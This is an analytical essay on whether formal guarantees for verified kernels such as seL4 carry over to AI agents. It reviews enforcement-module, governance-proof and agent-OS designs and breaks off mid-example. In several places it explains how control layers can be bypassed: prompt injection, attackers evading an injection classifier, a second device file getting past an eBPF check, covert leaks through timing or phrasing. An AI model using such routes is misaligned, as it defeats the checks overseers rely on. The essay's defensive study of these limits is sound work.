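# Whether Formal Guarantees in Foundational Software Carry Over to AI Systems Built on It

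## What a verified layer guarantees and what transfer means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a written specification requires. Engineers apply it mostly to foundational layers, meaning software that many other programs run on or call, such as operating system kernels and cryptographic libraries. The proofs take years of work. Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4*, an overview of the kernel of that name, that only highly reusable software can justify the effort.

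AI agents now run on such layers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and ordinary code carries them out. Nobody has proved a language model correct, and it is unclear what the specification would be. The question of transfer is whether a guarantee proved for a layer also guarantees something about the AI system above it. The answer depends on exactly what the proof covers. seL4 is a good example to study because its developers have published both their theorems and their assumptions in detail.

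### Specification, proof and refinement

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a single bug can do arbitrary damage. Linux keeps its file systems, network code and device drivers there, and *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) estimates that this code totals about 20 million lines. seL4 is a microkernel of roughly 10,000 lines that leaves all of those services to ordinary programs. It mostly isolates programs from one another. Each program has its own memory, and programs communicate only through channels that the system's designer set up.

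seL4 controls permissions through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that permits certain operations on one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. The term does not refer here to an AI system's abilities. The kernel stores the tokens in its own memory, out of reach of the programs that use them. When a program requests an operation, the kernel checks whether the capability permits it and, if so, performs it "with no further questions asked", in the words of the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4*.

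A specification is a mathematical statement of what the code must do. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that decides whether a string such as "aaab" fits the pattern "any number of a's, then a b". The survey first defines fitting with a set of rules, then writes the program and proves that it answers yes exactly when the string satisfies those rules. The proof covers every possible string, not only those someone thought to test. The rules could still contain a mistake, so the survey also connects them to an independent theory of such patterns. This helps, but the definition used in that theory must then be trusted.

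For seL4 the specification describes the effect of every system call without fixing how the kernel achieves it. The link from specification to code is refinement. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, define it through behaviours, where a behaviour is a possible run of the system as a sequence of states. A program C refines a specification A if the behaviours of C, as far as users can observe them, are a subset of those of A:

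behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)

Nobody can list all the runs of a kernel, so the proof considers one execution step at a time. Klein and colleagues choose a relation R that pairs each concrete state s with an abstract state σ that represents it. They show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the code can move from s to s′, the specification can move from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds. If R also holds between the initial states, the specification allows every run of the code.

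For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any runnable thread or idle. A more detailed specification narrows this to a round-robin by priority, and the C code implements the round-robin with linked queues. Each level permits less than the one above it. Because refinement is transitive, the two proofs linking these levels combine into one that runs from the abstract specification to the C code. On some processors, a separate tool extends the chain to the compiled binary, so users need not trust the compiler. The program Isabelle/HOL checks every step down to the C code. Heiser puts the original proof at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines, for 8,500 lines of C.

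### What the seL4 theorems state

Functional correctness is the refinement result, meaning that the kernel does nothing its specification does not allow. Klein and colleagues derive from it that the kernel never crashes, that every system call terminates, and that no malformed argument or buffer overflow can subvert it. They model programs above the kernel as able to change anything within their reach in any way, so the proof covers all user behaviour, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious". This is the most important point for AI, because that behaviour includes a language model's unpredictable outputs.

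Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that anyone built the right system, since "the right system" is not a formal concept. They could still prove further properties of the specification, and refinement then carried those properties down to the code. This greatly reduced the work required, and proving integrity took 7.4 person-months.

The integrity theorem concerns changes that an access-control policy does not authorise. The designer writes this policy as a graph whose nodes are groups of programs and memory and whose arrows are rights such as Read, Write and Send. If the rights in the running system do not exceed the policy, each kernel operation changes only what the policy allows the current program to change. A companion theorem, authority confinement, establishes that no operation gives a program more rights than the policy contains, so the same guarantee holds for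 every later operation. Neither theorem applies if the policy lets one group hand rights to another, or lets an untrusted program take full control of a neighbour.

Confidentiality is harder to state, because reading data doesn't change it. Klein and colleagues use a form of noninterference, the property that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. They compare two runs whose starting states agree on everything that is allowed to influence a given observer but may differ in any other way. After one step, the two results must still look the same to that observer, and the theorem extends this to whole runs. While attempting the proof, the team found that seL4's original scheduler could let one partition of the system influence when another ran, and they had to change the kernel. They also had to remove some freedom from the specification, because a specification that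 lets a public variable be either 0 or 1 permits a program that sets it according to a secret.

### Assumptions and omissions

Every one of these theorems is conditional. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply but that the proof does not cover, and the verification boundary is the line between the two. For seL4, Klein and colleagues and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* place the following outside the boundary:

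- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware, including the caches and the unit that translates memory addresses. Heiser adds that physical tampering, or an attack such as Rowhammer that flips bits through repeated memory access, voids the guarantee.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, which brings the kernel into its first consistent state.
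- Devices with direct memory access (DMA), which can write to memory without going through the processor. Either the system has none, or someone must separately ensure that they and their drivers behave, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.
- Correct configuration. The security theorems start from a system whose rights already match the policy. For confidentiality, the designer must also disable all interrupts except the timer's.

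Klein and colleagues made configuration easier with a start-up program that sets up access rights from a written description. As of 2014, their proof covered the program's design but not yet its C code. Engineers also need to know whether a given machine has loaded the verified kernel, so they use attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of the code it loaded.

The largest omission is that none of the formal models represents how long an operation takes. The confidentiality theorem therefore does not rule out programs that infer secrets from delays, as the Spectre attacks on processors do. Heiser also notes that the verification applies only to a single processor core. Coverage varies by platform too, and the seL4 Foundation did not announce the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until 2026. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness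 defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code around it. This is the developers' own record, but it is what one would expect if the proofs are sound and the risk lies in the assumptions.

A verified cryptographic library gives a narrower guarantee. Its developers typically prove that each routine computes the function in a mathematical definition of the algorithm, that it never reads or writes outside its memory, and often that its sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on secret keys. They do not prove that the algorithm is hard to break, which remains a conjecture, or that the calling program keeps its keys safe. The library will sign a fraudulent payment order as correctly as an honest one. (Auditors have found flaws in some verified libraries, which is a separate matter from these limits of scope.)

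### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical firm lets an AI agent read its email and pay its invoices on a machine that runs verified seL4. The agent holds one capability to read the mailbox and another to call a payment component. Only the payment component can reach the bank. The agent has no capability to the firm's ledger or to any other program's memory.

Transfer can mean that the kernel's theorem still holds once the agent is running. It does, because the proof covers every possible user program, including a language model. The exception is direct memory access (DMA). An agent needs a network connection, and probably a graphics processor if the language model runs on the same machine, and both kinds of device commonly access memory directly. Their drivers run above the kernel, but a bad one can break the assumptions behind the proof. The usual remedy is a hardware unit that restricts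 which memory devices can access, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no verified configuration that takes such a unit into account.

Transfer more usefully means that the agent inherits a limit on its effects. Whatever text the language model produces, the agent cannot alter the ledger, and it can reach the bank only through the payment component. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* describes the same limit for old, unverified code, which cannot harm separate trusted code "if the system is set up correctly". The limit depends on that condition. If an engineer gives the agent a direct capability to the bank connection for convenience, the agent can bypass the payment component, even though every theorem about seL4 remains true.

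In its strongest sense, transfer means that the agent is itself correct or safe. The developers of seL4 are clear that their kernel does not guarantee this. Asked whether running seL4 makes a system secure, the seL4 Foundation answers "Not automatically, no." June Andronick, one of the kernel's verifiers, makes the same point in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* and adds that the system's design, initialisation and trusted components must also be right.

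Suppose a fraudster emails the firm, posing as a supplier. The email announces a new bank account and includes an invoice for 480 euros, for goods that nobody ordered. The language model treats the email as genuine and outputs a payment request, and the agent calls the payment component. The kernel confirms that the agent's capability permits the call and delivers it to the payment component, which sends the money.

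The kernel has behaved exactly as proved. Functional correctness holds, because the specification requires the kernel to deliver a call from a program with the right capability. Integrity holds because the agent changed only what the policy let it change, and confidentiality holds because no information flowed where the policy forbids it. The firm has lost 480 euros, but paying a false invoice could not have violated any theorem about the kernel, because the specification has no notion of an invoice.

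### Boundary properties and content properties

The firm could have done better with the same kernel by placing a reference monitor between the agent and the payment component. A reference monitor checks every attempted operation against a policy before allowing it, so this one would refuse any payment above 500 euros. Heiser describes a standard technique for inserting a monitor, in which the designer gives a program a capability that leads to the monitor, and the monitor holds the capability to the real resource.

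The kernel cannot apply that rule itself, because it works with objects and rights and has no representation of euros. It provides complete mediation, which means that no effect can reach the outside without passing the check. The check is separate code that needs its own specification and proof.

Boundary properties, which a program can check from the action, its arguments and the state of the system, can prevent serious harm. One example is "no payment above 500 euros". Another is "no more than 2,000 euros a day", which the firm would also want, since otherwise the agent could pay 480 euros twenty times. A third is a rule that payments go only to accounts on an approved list, which would have stopped this fraud, provided that the agent had no right to edit the list.

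"This invoice is genuine" is a content property. It depends on what the email means and whether goods ever arrived, so checking the amount and account number is not enough. The firm can approximate it by paying only invoices that match a purchase order on file, which a monitor can check. But this check would pass a fraudster who has seen a real order number and reject an honest supplier who mistyped one. The semantic gap is the difference between what the firm means by its policy ("genuine") and what a layer can enforce ("matches a record"). The gap is wider if the agent also writes a weekly payment summary for the firm's accountant. A monitor can ensure that the summary goes only to the accountant, but whether it is truthful depends on what its sentences mean.

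## The argument for a verified layer beneath AI

A verified kernel would not have recognised the false invoice, and the case for building AI systems on one does not depend on its doing so. The case concerns where anyone can prove anything useful at all. It has seven premises:

1. Every program relies on the layers beneath it, so a flaw in a low layer can undo the security of everything above.
2. Kernels and cryptographic libraries are small and have stable interfaces, so people can verify them and the proofs stay useful for years.
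3. Their specifications do not refer to their users. A kernel delivers a message in the same way for a bank and for a game.
4. Many systems reuse them, which spreads the cost of the proof.
5. Their guarantees hold whatever the program above is trying to do.
6. The behaviour of an AI model has none of these features.
7. An AI system can affect the outside world only through the layers beneath it.

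The conclusion is that engineers should place guarantees beneath the model, where proof is feasible, rather than in the model itself.

*Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) gives the background to the first premise. Engineers build each layer assuming that the lower ones behave correctly, and security often fails where that assumption is wrong. A proof is attractive because it rules out a whole class of attacks without anyone having to list them, but it excludes only the mismatches between layers that its model can express.

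*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion article in The Next Web, supports the sixth premise with a test from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study required a reference monitor to be tamperproof, to check every access, and to be small enough to verify completely. A model fails all three conditions. Text it reads can override its instructions (an attack called prompt injection), it cannot reliably tell a command from data, and nobody can audit billions of parameters. The article therefore recommends placing a small policy engine between the model and whatever it tries to access. It claims only that this makes the surrounding system accountable, not that it makes the model safe.

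The premises are not equally strong. The sixth is slightly overstated, since thousands of products reuse the same few models. But it is right that models are too large for anyone to verify, change their behaviour from one version to the next, and lack a specification. The seventh depends on the installation, and it is false of any agent that has a spare password or a second network connection.

The third premise causes more trouble. A kernel's specification is neutral between users, but the limits people want to place on AI systems depend on the user. A ban on payments above 500 euros makes sense for one firm but not for another. Chong and colleagues conclude that no single set of security guarantees is right for every system, because the right ones may depend on the application and its deployment. A layer for AI therefore needs both a general mechanism that checks actions and a policy written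 for each deployment. The analogy with kernels supports verifying the mechanism but gives no reason to think the policy is right.

Earlier versions of the argument were more ambitious. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only on hardware and software that provably meet human requirements. They expected AI systems to find the proofs and people to check them with simple, trusted programs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues named three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification within the model. The world model would connect a theorem to actual harm. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 leave it out but keep the specification and the checking, which they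 apply at the point where a command or tool call leaves the AI system.

### Signed rules and an enforcement module

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to a worst case, an AI system that seeks catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", which includes the full source code of everything around it and knowledge of every vulnerability. They argue that better training, alignment and human oversight can reduce accidents but cannot stop such a system. A person needs at least 100 milliseconds to react, while a processor core executes billions of instructions a second.

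Their design centres on a rule enforcement module, which receives each command from the AI system and either passes it on or replaces it with a permitted one, which may be a command to do nothing. An interpreter translates the rules from near-natural language into a formal notation, and a rule engine applies them. The engine is deterministic, its inputs are bounded, and the rules may not use recursion, so each rule amounts to a Boolean expression, a decision tree or a finite state machine. Existing tools can exhaustively test or verify such programs. The engine's decision depends only on the command, the rules and the current state, so a daily spending limit would work only if something else kept the running total.

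The rules are data, separate from the engine, so traffic specialists could change them without help from programmers. This separation also makes the rules a target, because an AI system that could edit them would not need to defeat the engine. Wang and colleagues therefore surround the module with what they call a secure platform. The module runs on its own controller, which has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that helps check software as the machine starts.

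Officials sign new rules on a separate machine that stays offline. The machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the rules file. A chip inside a USB key signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the controller, over an insecure channel if necessary. The module recomputes the hash and accepts the rules only if the signature matches. The design can also require several officials to sign.

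Wang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- H1: The AI system and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- H2: The AI system attacks only through software and networks. It cannot, for example, use a robot to solder a wire.
- H3: People can write a reasonable set of rules that covers foreseeable risks and, if fully enforced, keeps critical systems from threatening society.

The main example is a self-driving car. The AI system proposes steering, acceleration and braking, but only the controller connects to the sensors, the steering and the brakes. One rule limits the steering angle according to the car's speed. If the AI system proposes a sharp turn on a motorway, the controller substitutes the largest permitted angle.

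That rule is a boundary property because the controller can check it using two numbers. Another suggested rule is to slow down or brake for obstacles, but the controller can apply it only if something has already recognised the obstacle in the sensor data. In most self-driving cars, another learned model does this, and the proof does not cover that model.

### What the proof establishes

Wang and colleagues list nine paths of attack, argue that the design blocks each one, and then give a formal proof. Its central premise is H3 in symbols. Let rectify(c, r, s) be the command that the module outputs when the AI system sends command c, the rules are r and the car is in state s. H3 states that some rule set q exists such that, for every command c and every state s,

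rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s)

The rest of the proof has four steps:

1. The controller's signature check succeeds only if the loaded module is identical to the one that the developers signed.
2. The module's own signature check succeeds only if the loaded rules are identical to q.
3. The signed module computes rectify, by definition, so its output is rectify(c, q, s).
4. By H3, that output is acceptable.

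As printed, the last step of the proof cites itself as its justification and equates a single command with a set of commands. Both errors are easy to fix. The larger problem is that the conclusion is little more than H3 with signatures added. The first two steps establish that nobody swapped the files, and the third assumes a correct implementation. The fourth assumes the substantive safety claim, that the rules can turn any command from a malicious superintelligence into an acceptable one. The proof also requires officials to have found and signed q, but H3 is only the claim that q exists.

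H3 is hard to satisfy. A module that blocked everything would satisfy it if doing nothing were always acceptable, but a car heading for a wall has to brake. In the formal model, silence from the AI system counts as a command to do nothing, so the rules must turn silence into braking when necessary. Rules that could do this in every state would amount to a complete emergency driving system. The formal version of H3 is also stronger than the informal one, which covers only foreseeable risks. Wang and colleagues state that whether the rules are complete is not a technical question and is outside their scope. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the "provable safety" in their subtitle depends on the rules being complete, which they did not study.

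The defence of the operating system has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that the AI system could reach the steering directly only by subverting the controller's operating system, and that the TPM prevents this by ensuring that the operating system runs as intended. Signed boot refuses to load software without a valid signature, and measured boot records a hash of whatever the machine loaded. These checks identify the software but don't show that it is free of flaws, so an attacker can exploit a flaw after start-up without altering the file that the machine checked. The prototype runs Linux, and the adversary is assumed to know every vulnerability in its very large kernel, so the defence fails under that assumption.

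If the controller ran seL4, a verified kernel, a proof would replace the assumption that the system software enforces its access rules. The proof would hold only under the usual conditions on hardware, devices and configuration.

The formal proof also does not rule out commands that bypass the module. It has symbols for commands, rules, keys and hashes but none for the operating system or the steering, so it cannot represent the claim that every command to the car comes from the module. This property, called complete mediation, depends in the prototype on a few lines of eBPF, a mechanism for running small checks inside the Linux kernel. The check blocks every process except the module's from opening the file that represents the car's controls. It identifies that file by name, so a process with administrator rights could probably bypass the check by creating a second file for the same device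 under another name.

The cryptographic axioms are stronger than anything cryptographers have proved. One is that two inputs have the same hash only if they are identical. This is false because there are infinitely many possible inputs but only finitely many hashes of a fixed length. Cryptographers believe the weaker claim that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash using a feasible amount of computation. Another axiom is that verifying a signature returns the original data, but verification in Ed25519, one of the schemes Wang and colleagues list, only accepts or rejects the signature.

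Under the standard security property for signatures, an attacker with limited computing power who can first obtain signatures on messages of its choice has only a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new message. The axioms cannot express this property because they do not include an attacker, a limit on computation or probability. A more careful proof would use credible premises to reach a slightly weaker conclusion: given certain conjectures, the controller has only a negligible probability of loading an unauthorised module.

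"Infinite intelligence" fits such conjectures only if the term is read narrowly. An adversary with unlimited computation could derive a private key from the public one and sign anything. Wang and colleagues evidently mean unlimited knowledge and ingenuity with limited computation. They calculate that eight billion people, each with a 128-core processor, would need about 6 × 10^47 years to find a 256-bit key by trying keys one at a time.

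They also claim that exhaustive search is the only possible attack, which is wrong for the signature schemes they name. The best known methods of breaking RSA are far faster than trying every key, and a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. An extremely intelligent adversary is also the most likely to discover a better method. The guarantee therefore depends on the conjecture that no efficient method exists and, if quantum computers arrive, on newer schemes. That conjecture may well be true, and cryptography is still the strongest part of the design.

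The experiments tested an error-prone model on known grids, far short of the threat model's hostile superintelligence in traffic. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, planned routes on grids with passable and impassable squares. There were ten random maps of each size, with ten trials. The model alone succeeded in 90% of trials on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 grids and 10% on 7×7 grids. With the module it succeeded every time. The module had a perfect map, rejected each illegal step and sent feedback until the model proposed a legal one, so the improvement came partly from repeated attempts.

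In further tests, Linux blocked attempts to run a tampered module, read a tampered rule file and open the control device from another process. Standard security features evidently work against simple tampering. The reported experiments do not include formal verification of the module, although its simplicity is the main reason for trusting it.

### Machine-checked proofs of governance

Alan McCann, of the company Mashin, reports machine-checked proofs of a mechanism of this kind in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026). The paper contains 454 theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle/HOL, and presents 30 of them as core results. The theorems concern programs that use language models, tools and stored memory through Mashin's workflow system.

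In the formal model, a program acts only by emitting directives, such as a call to a language model or a web request, which a handler carries out. McCann represents each program as an interaction tree, a possibly infinite tree in which every node is a final result, a silent step of computation, or an event whose answer decides which branch comes next. A governance operator G wraps the handler and makes four checks on each directive, on matters such as trust and permission. If all four pass, G performs the input or output and then adds three further governance events, one of which records where the effect came from. If a check fails, the program loops forever and has no further effect.

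The safety predicate, gov_safe, uses a flag that starts as false. I/O is safe only when the flag is true, and a governance check sets it to true. A program that performs I/O without any prior check therefore fails the predicate. The main theorem states that, for every handler h and every program t,

gov_safe(false, interp(G(h), t))

where interp(G(h), t) is the run of t through the governed handler. Programs may run for ever, so ordinary induction over finite structures does not suffice. McCann uses coinduction, which shows that safety survives each step without requiring a last one. The theorem covers every possible answer from a language model, much as the seL4 proof covers every possible user program.

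The predicate is weaker than it sounds, though. The flag becomes true after any check, even one that ends in a refusal, and nothing sets it back to false. A program could make one check, receive a refusal and then send a thousand unchecked payments, and it would still count as safe. By definition, however, the operator G repeats the checks for every directive and stops on a refusal, and a separate theorem establishes that a denied directive produces no I/O. The stronger property therefore appears to hold in the formal model, but the main theorem does not state it.

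The theorem also holds regardless of what the checks allow, so a policy that permits everything satisfies it as well as a strict one does. As with H3, the proof covers the mechanism but not the choice of policy.

*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) shows that if every check passes, a governed program performs the same I/O and returns the same result as the ungoverned one, apart from silent steps and the governance events themselves. A safety layer therefore need not make a system less capable at the work it permits. The result does not apply after a refusal, when the program hangs. Hanging is harmless in an invoice agent but dangerous in the controller of a moving car.

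McCann also claims that this kind of governance "strictly subsumes" filtering a model's outputs. His theorems show that a filtered handler satisfies gov_safe once G wraps it, and that filtering alone does not guarantee mediation. They do not show that mediation catches what a filter would catch, and elsewhere McCann leaves harmful, biased or false outputs outside the formalisation.

One of McCann's results bears on the premise that nobody can verify a model. He argues, on paper and not in Rocq, that any system making semantic judgments needs a component that it cannot fully analyse. He appeals to Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The argument does not work, because the theorem does not rule out proving such a property for one particular program, as the seL4 team did. The strong practical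 case for treating models as opaque rests instead on their size and their lack of a specification.

Everything so far concerns a model of the software. Mashin's actual runtime is an Elixir program on the Erlang virtual machine, and McCann connects the model to it mainly by testing. He wrote a Rocq specification of the runtime's decisions, copied it by hand into a 148-line reference interpreter, and compared the interpreter's decisions with the runtime's on 10,000 randomly generated inputs for each of seven properties.

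On the 188th input, the specification allowed a command that the runtime denied, because two parts of the runtime used different names for the same permission. The bug made the runtime stricter than the specification, which is the safer kind of error. Ordinary unit tests had missed it because each part worked correctly on its own. After the repair, McCann found no disagreements between the specification and the runtime.

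McCann's accounts of these tests conflict. In the abstract, he writes that they compared the specification with the running system, but in the limitations section he writes that they compared it with a reference interpreter and not with the runtime directly. The bug is evidence for the first account, since it was in the runtime's own table of permissions. He also overstates the evidence when he describes it as meeting the same standard as seL4's. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's specification allows every behaviour of the C code, whereas random tests only sample behaviours.

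Some of the decision code is automatically translated from the Rocq development into OCaml, but the translation, the bridge to the runtime, the Erlang virtual machine and the operating system all remain in the trusted base. McCann is more exact in the companion paper. He describes the theorems as statements about an abstract architecture and its interpreter, and says they are not "end-to-end guarantees about compiled binaries".

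### Operating systems for agents

Two designs from 2026 extend the idea to a whole operating system for agents, though neither comes with a machine-checked proof. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, place a mandatory layer between agents and the language models, tools and stored memory that they use. It runs above an ordinary operating system. Each agent has a signed identity card that sets a ceiling on its permissions, and the permissions in force are the intersection of what the developer, the operator and the current context allow:

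S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

An agent that creates a helper can pass on only permissions it already has. Zou and colleagues conclude that permissions cannot grow along a chain of delegation, so a careless operator cannot exceed the signed ceiling. If the implementation is correct, this follows from the definitions, and it resembles authority confinement in seL4. The rule does not protect against a ceiling that the developer set too high.

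Their other main guarantee concerns malicious tools. Before a tool starts, the layer computes a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use and installs it in the Linux kernel through eBPF. The list also restricts every process the tool starts. The guarantee assumes a correct host kernel, an uncompromised signing key at the central registry and no route around the layer. Zou and colleagues hold whoever deploys the system responsible for the last of these. The list also depends on a judgment about whether the action fits the user's goal. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, but a language model may decide the ambiguous ones, so the list could be wrong even if Linux enforces it perfectly.

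Zou and colleagues make weaker claims about the parts of the design that handle meaning. A classifier based on a language model looks for malicious instructions in incoming text, but they acknowledge that an attacker who understands the classifier can write text that it misses. Labels on stored memories track which items came from untrusted sources, but an attacker who blurs the boundary between sources may get an item labeled as more trustworthy than it is. Zou and colleagues have deferred formal proofs of the permission rules to companion publications.

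*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) goes further and removes the agent's access to the ordinary system interface. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest of the documents, web domains, tools and outputs its task requires. A build tool then creates a restricted environment, or capsule, that contains only the operations the manifest allows. If the manifest omits network access, the capsule contains no code for opening a connection. Beneath the capsule, a minimal "Ghost Kernel" isolates agents from one another. A "Logic Shutter" compares each request with the manifest, and a gateway holds the passwords and performs the external action.

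An invoice agent on this system would have an operation for requesting payments but none for running arbitrary programs. The fraudulent request for 480 euros would still match its manifest. Zhao and colleagues call for human confirmation of high-risk actions, such as transfers of funds, so an employee would have to catch the false invoice.

Permitted operations can also combine to produce a forbidden result. An agent might fetch confidential data, summarise it, write the summary into a declared document and upload the document, while every call stays within its manifest. Zhao and colleagues propose labelling data by source and analysing the routes it can take to the outside. Even then, an agent could leak information through the timing of its calls, the length of its outputs or its choice between two acceptable phrasings. They aim to make such leaks slow and visible but do not claim to eliminate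 them.

Zhao and colleagues' design is conceptual, and it assumes a trustworthy Ghost Kernel as well as manifests and approvals from trusted people. They want the kernel formally verified, on the model of seL4, and also the most critical parts of the layers above it. They regard a complete proof from the manifest to the agent's actual behaviour as difficult. They leave theorems about which combinations of individually permitted operations are safe to future work.

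## When a proof about a layer extends to what runs on it

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied when guarantees about separate components combine into a guarantee about the whole system. Limits on what a system does, such as a cap on payments, combine well as long as each component's assumptions hold, but guarantees of secrecy can fail in the whole system even when every component is secure by itself.

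### Assumptions and guarantees

The basic method is assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. For properties of single runs, the rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨C⟩

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ stands for the two components running together. If M₁ guarantees what M₂ assumes, the combined system guarantees C, assuming only A.

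Take the firm whose AI agent pays invoices through a monitor and a payment component. Engineers prove that the monitor forwards at most four requests a day, none above 500 euros, whatever the agent sends it. They also prove that if the payment component receives at most four requests a day, none above 500 euros, it sends out at most 2,000 euros a day. It can do this without a running total, as long as it pays each request no more than once. The first proof establishes the condition that the second requires, so the daily limit holds whatever the agent does.

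Now suppose that each request also has a currency field, but the monitor checks only whether the number in the amount field is 500 or less. The agent requests four payments of 500 pounds sterling. The monitor forwards them, and the firm pays out more than 2,000 euros. Both proofs are still correct, but the rule no longer applies, because the monitor guarantees something weaker than the payment component assumes. Nobody could find this fault by examining either component alone. The permission bug that McCann found in Mashin's runtime was similar, because two parts that each worked correctly used different names for the same permission.

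Components often depend on each other. The monitor might send only well-formed requests as long as the payment component reports its payments correctly, while the payment component reports correctly as long as the requests are well-formed. This apparently circular reasoning is sound for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, provided that each component's guarantee holds for at least one step longer than the other's has held. No first violation can then occur, because if both guarantees have held so far, both must also hold at the next step.

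The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each of two components is guaranteed to send a message once it has received one from the other, both guarantees hold even if neither component ever sends a message.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes how Abadi and Lamport wrote assumptions about a component's surroundings into its specification. The specification permits every run in which the component behaves as desired and every run in which its surroundings violate those assumptions. Engineers can then work out from the components' specifications whether the combined system satisfies its own specification.

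seL4 fits this pattern. Its proof assumes nothing about the programs above it, but it does rely on unproved parts such as the hand-written assembly, the boot code, the hardware and the configuration. A monitor on seL4 still needs its own proof, which will probably assume that no other program can call the payment component. The kernel's integrity theorem can supply that assumption if someone has configured the access rights correctly.

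### What survives refinement

The seL4 team proved security properties of a specification and relied on refinement to carry them down to the C code. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain when this works. They represent a system as a set T of traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P. If a more concrete system T′ refines T, then

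T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P

so T′ satisfies P as well. Refinement only removes runs, and removing runs cannot introduce a bad one. Their examples of trace properties include access control and a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. "No payment above 500 euros" is another.

Noninterference is not a trace property, because nobody can tell from one run whether a different secret would have changed the output. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each member is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system. A system whose set of traces is T satisfies the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Removing some runs from T gives a different set, which may not belong to H. For example, a limit on mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, and removing the fastest runs can push the mean over the limit.

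They give a small example in which a valid refinement leaks a secret. A system has a secret bit h, and its specification allows the output to be 0, 1 or the value of h. Writing each run as a pair (secret, output), the specification permits four runs:

{(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}

An observer who sees the output 0 learns nothing, because h could be either value. A programmer then writes a system that always outputs h. It has two runs:

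{(0,0), (1,1)}

The specification permits both, so this is a correct refinement, but the output now reveals the secret completely. McLean points out that removing permitted outputs can be enough to create a leak, even if the implementation adds no new details through which information can escape.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the policy, so does every subset of it. Observational determinism requires that any two runs whose starting states look the same to a public observer continue to look the same. It is closed under subsets because removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this requirement. The four-run specification is not observationally deterministic, because with h = 0 the output can be 0 or 1. An engineer using this stricter definition would have had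 to fix the specification before anyone wrote the leaky program.

seL4's information-flow proof avoids the problem in the same way. Its definition of noninterference compares every relevant pair of runs and does not merely require that some matching run exist, so refinement preserves it. This is why the team had to remove some freedom from the specification.

A property of two runs also needs a different method of proof. One method is to run two copies of the system side by side and prove that they never differ in any way the observer can see. This turns a claim about pairs of runs into an ordinary safety property of the doubled system. Clarkson and Schneider generalise the method to any policy whose violations can always be shown with at most k finite runs. A system satisfies such a policy exactly when k copies of it, running together, satisfy a corresponding safety property.

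The distinction matters for AI because these proofs usually specify only that a language model may output anything. Every model refines that specification, including one that hides figures from the firm's ledger in the wording of a weekly summary. A limit that holds for arbitrary outputs therefore holds for any particular model. But the output of a particular model that has read the ledger may depend on it, even though arbitrary output need not. To keep the ledger secret, the designer has to keep it away from the model or keep the model's output away from the observer.

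### Secure components in a feedback loop

Connecting components can undermine secrecy too. Generalised noninterference, a version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, requires that for any two runs, some third run combine the secret inputs of one with all the public events of the other. A public observer can then never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. A related condition, deducibility security, also requires this.

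Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, report that two processes can each satisfy deducibility security while the system formed by connecting them does not. They consider this a practical problem because engineers verify only the security-relevant components of a system. An attacker may combine information from two components to learn something that neither would reveal alone.

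Daryl McCullough, one of their co-authors, had found a similar failure for generalised noninterference. McLean analyses his counterexample, which has two components, A and B:

- A receives secret messages and passes each one on after a while. When it receives a public "cancel" command, it eventually passes that on as well. If it is holding no secret message at that moment, it may publicly report "nothing to cancel", but it may also stay silent.
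- B works in the same way, except that it does not pass the command on and checks for secret messages when the command arrives.

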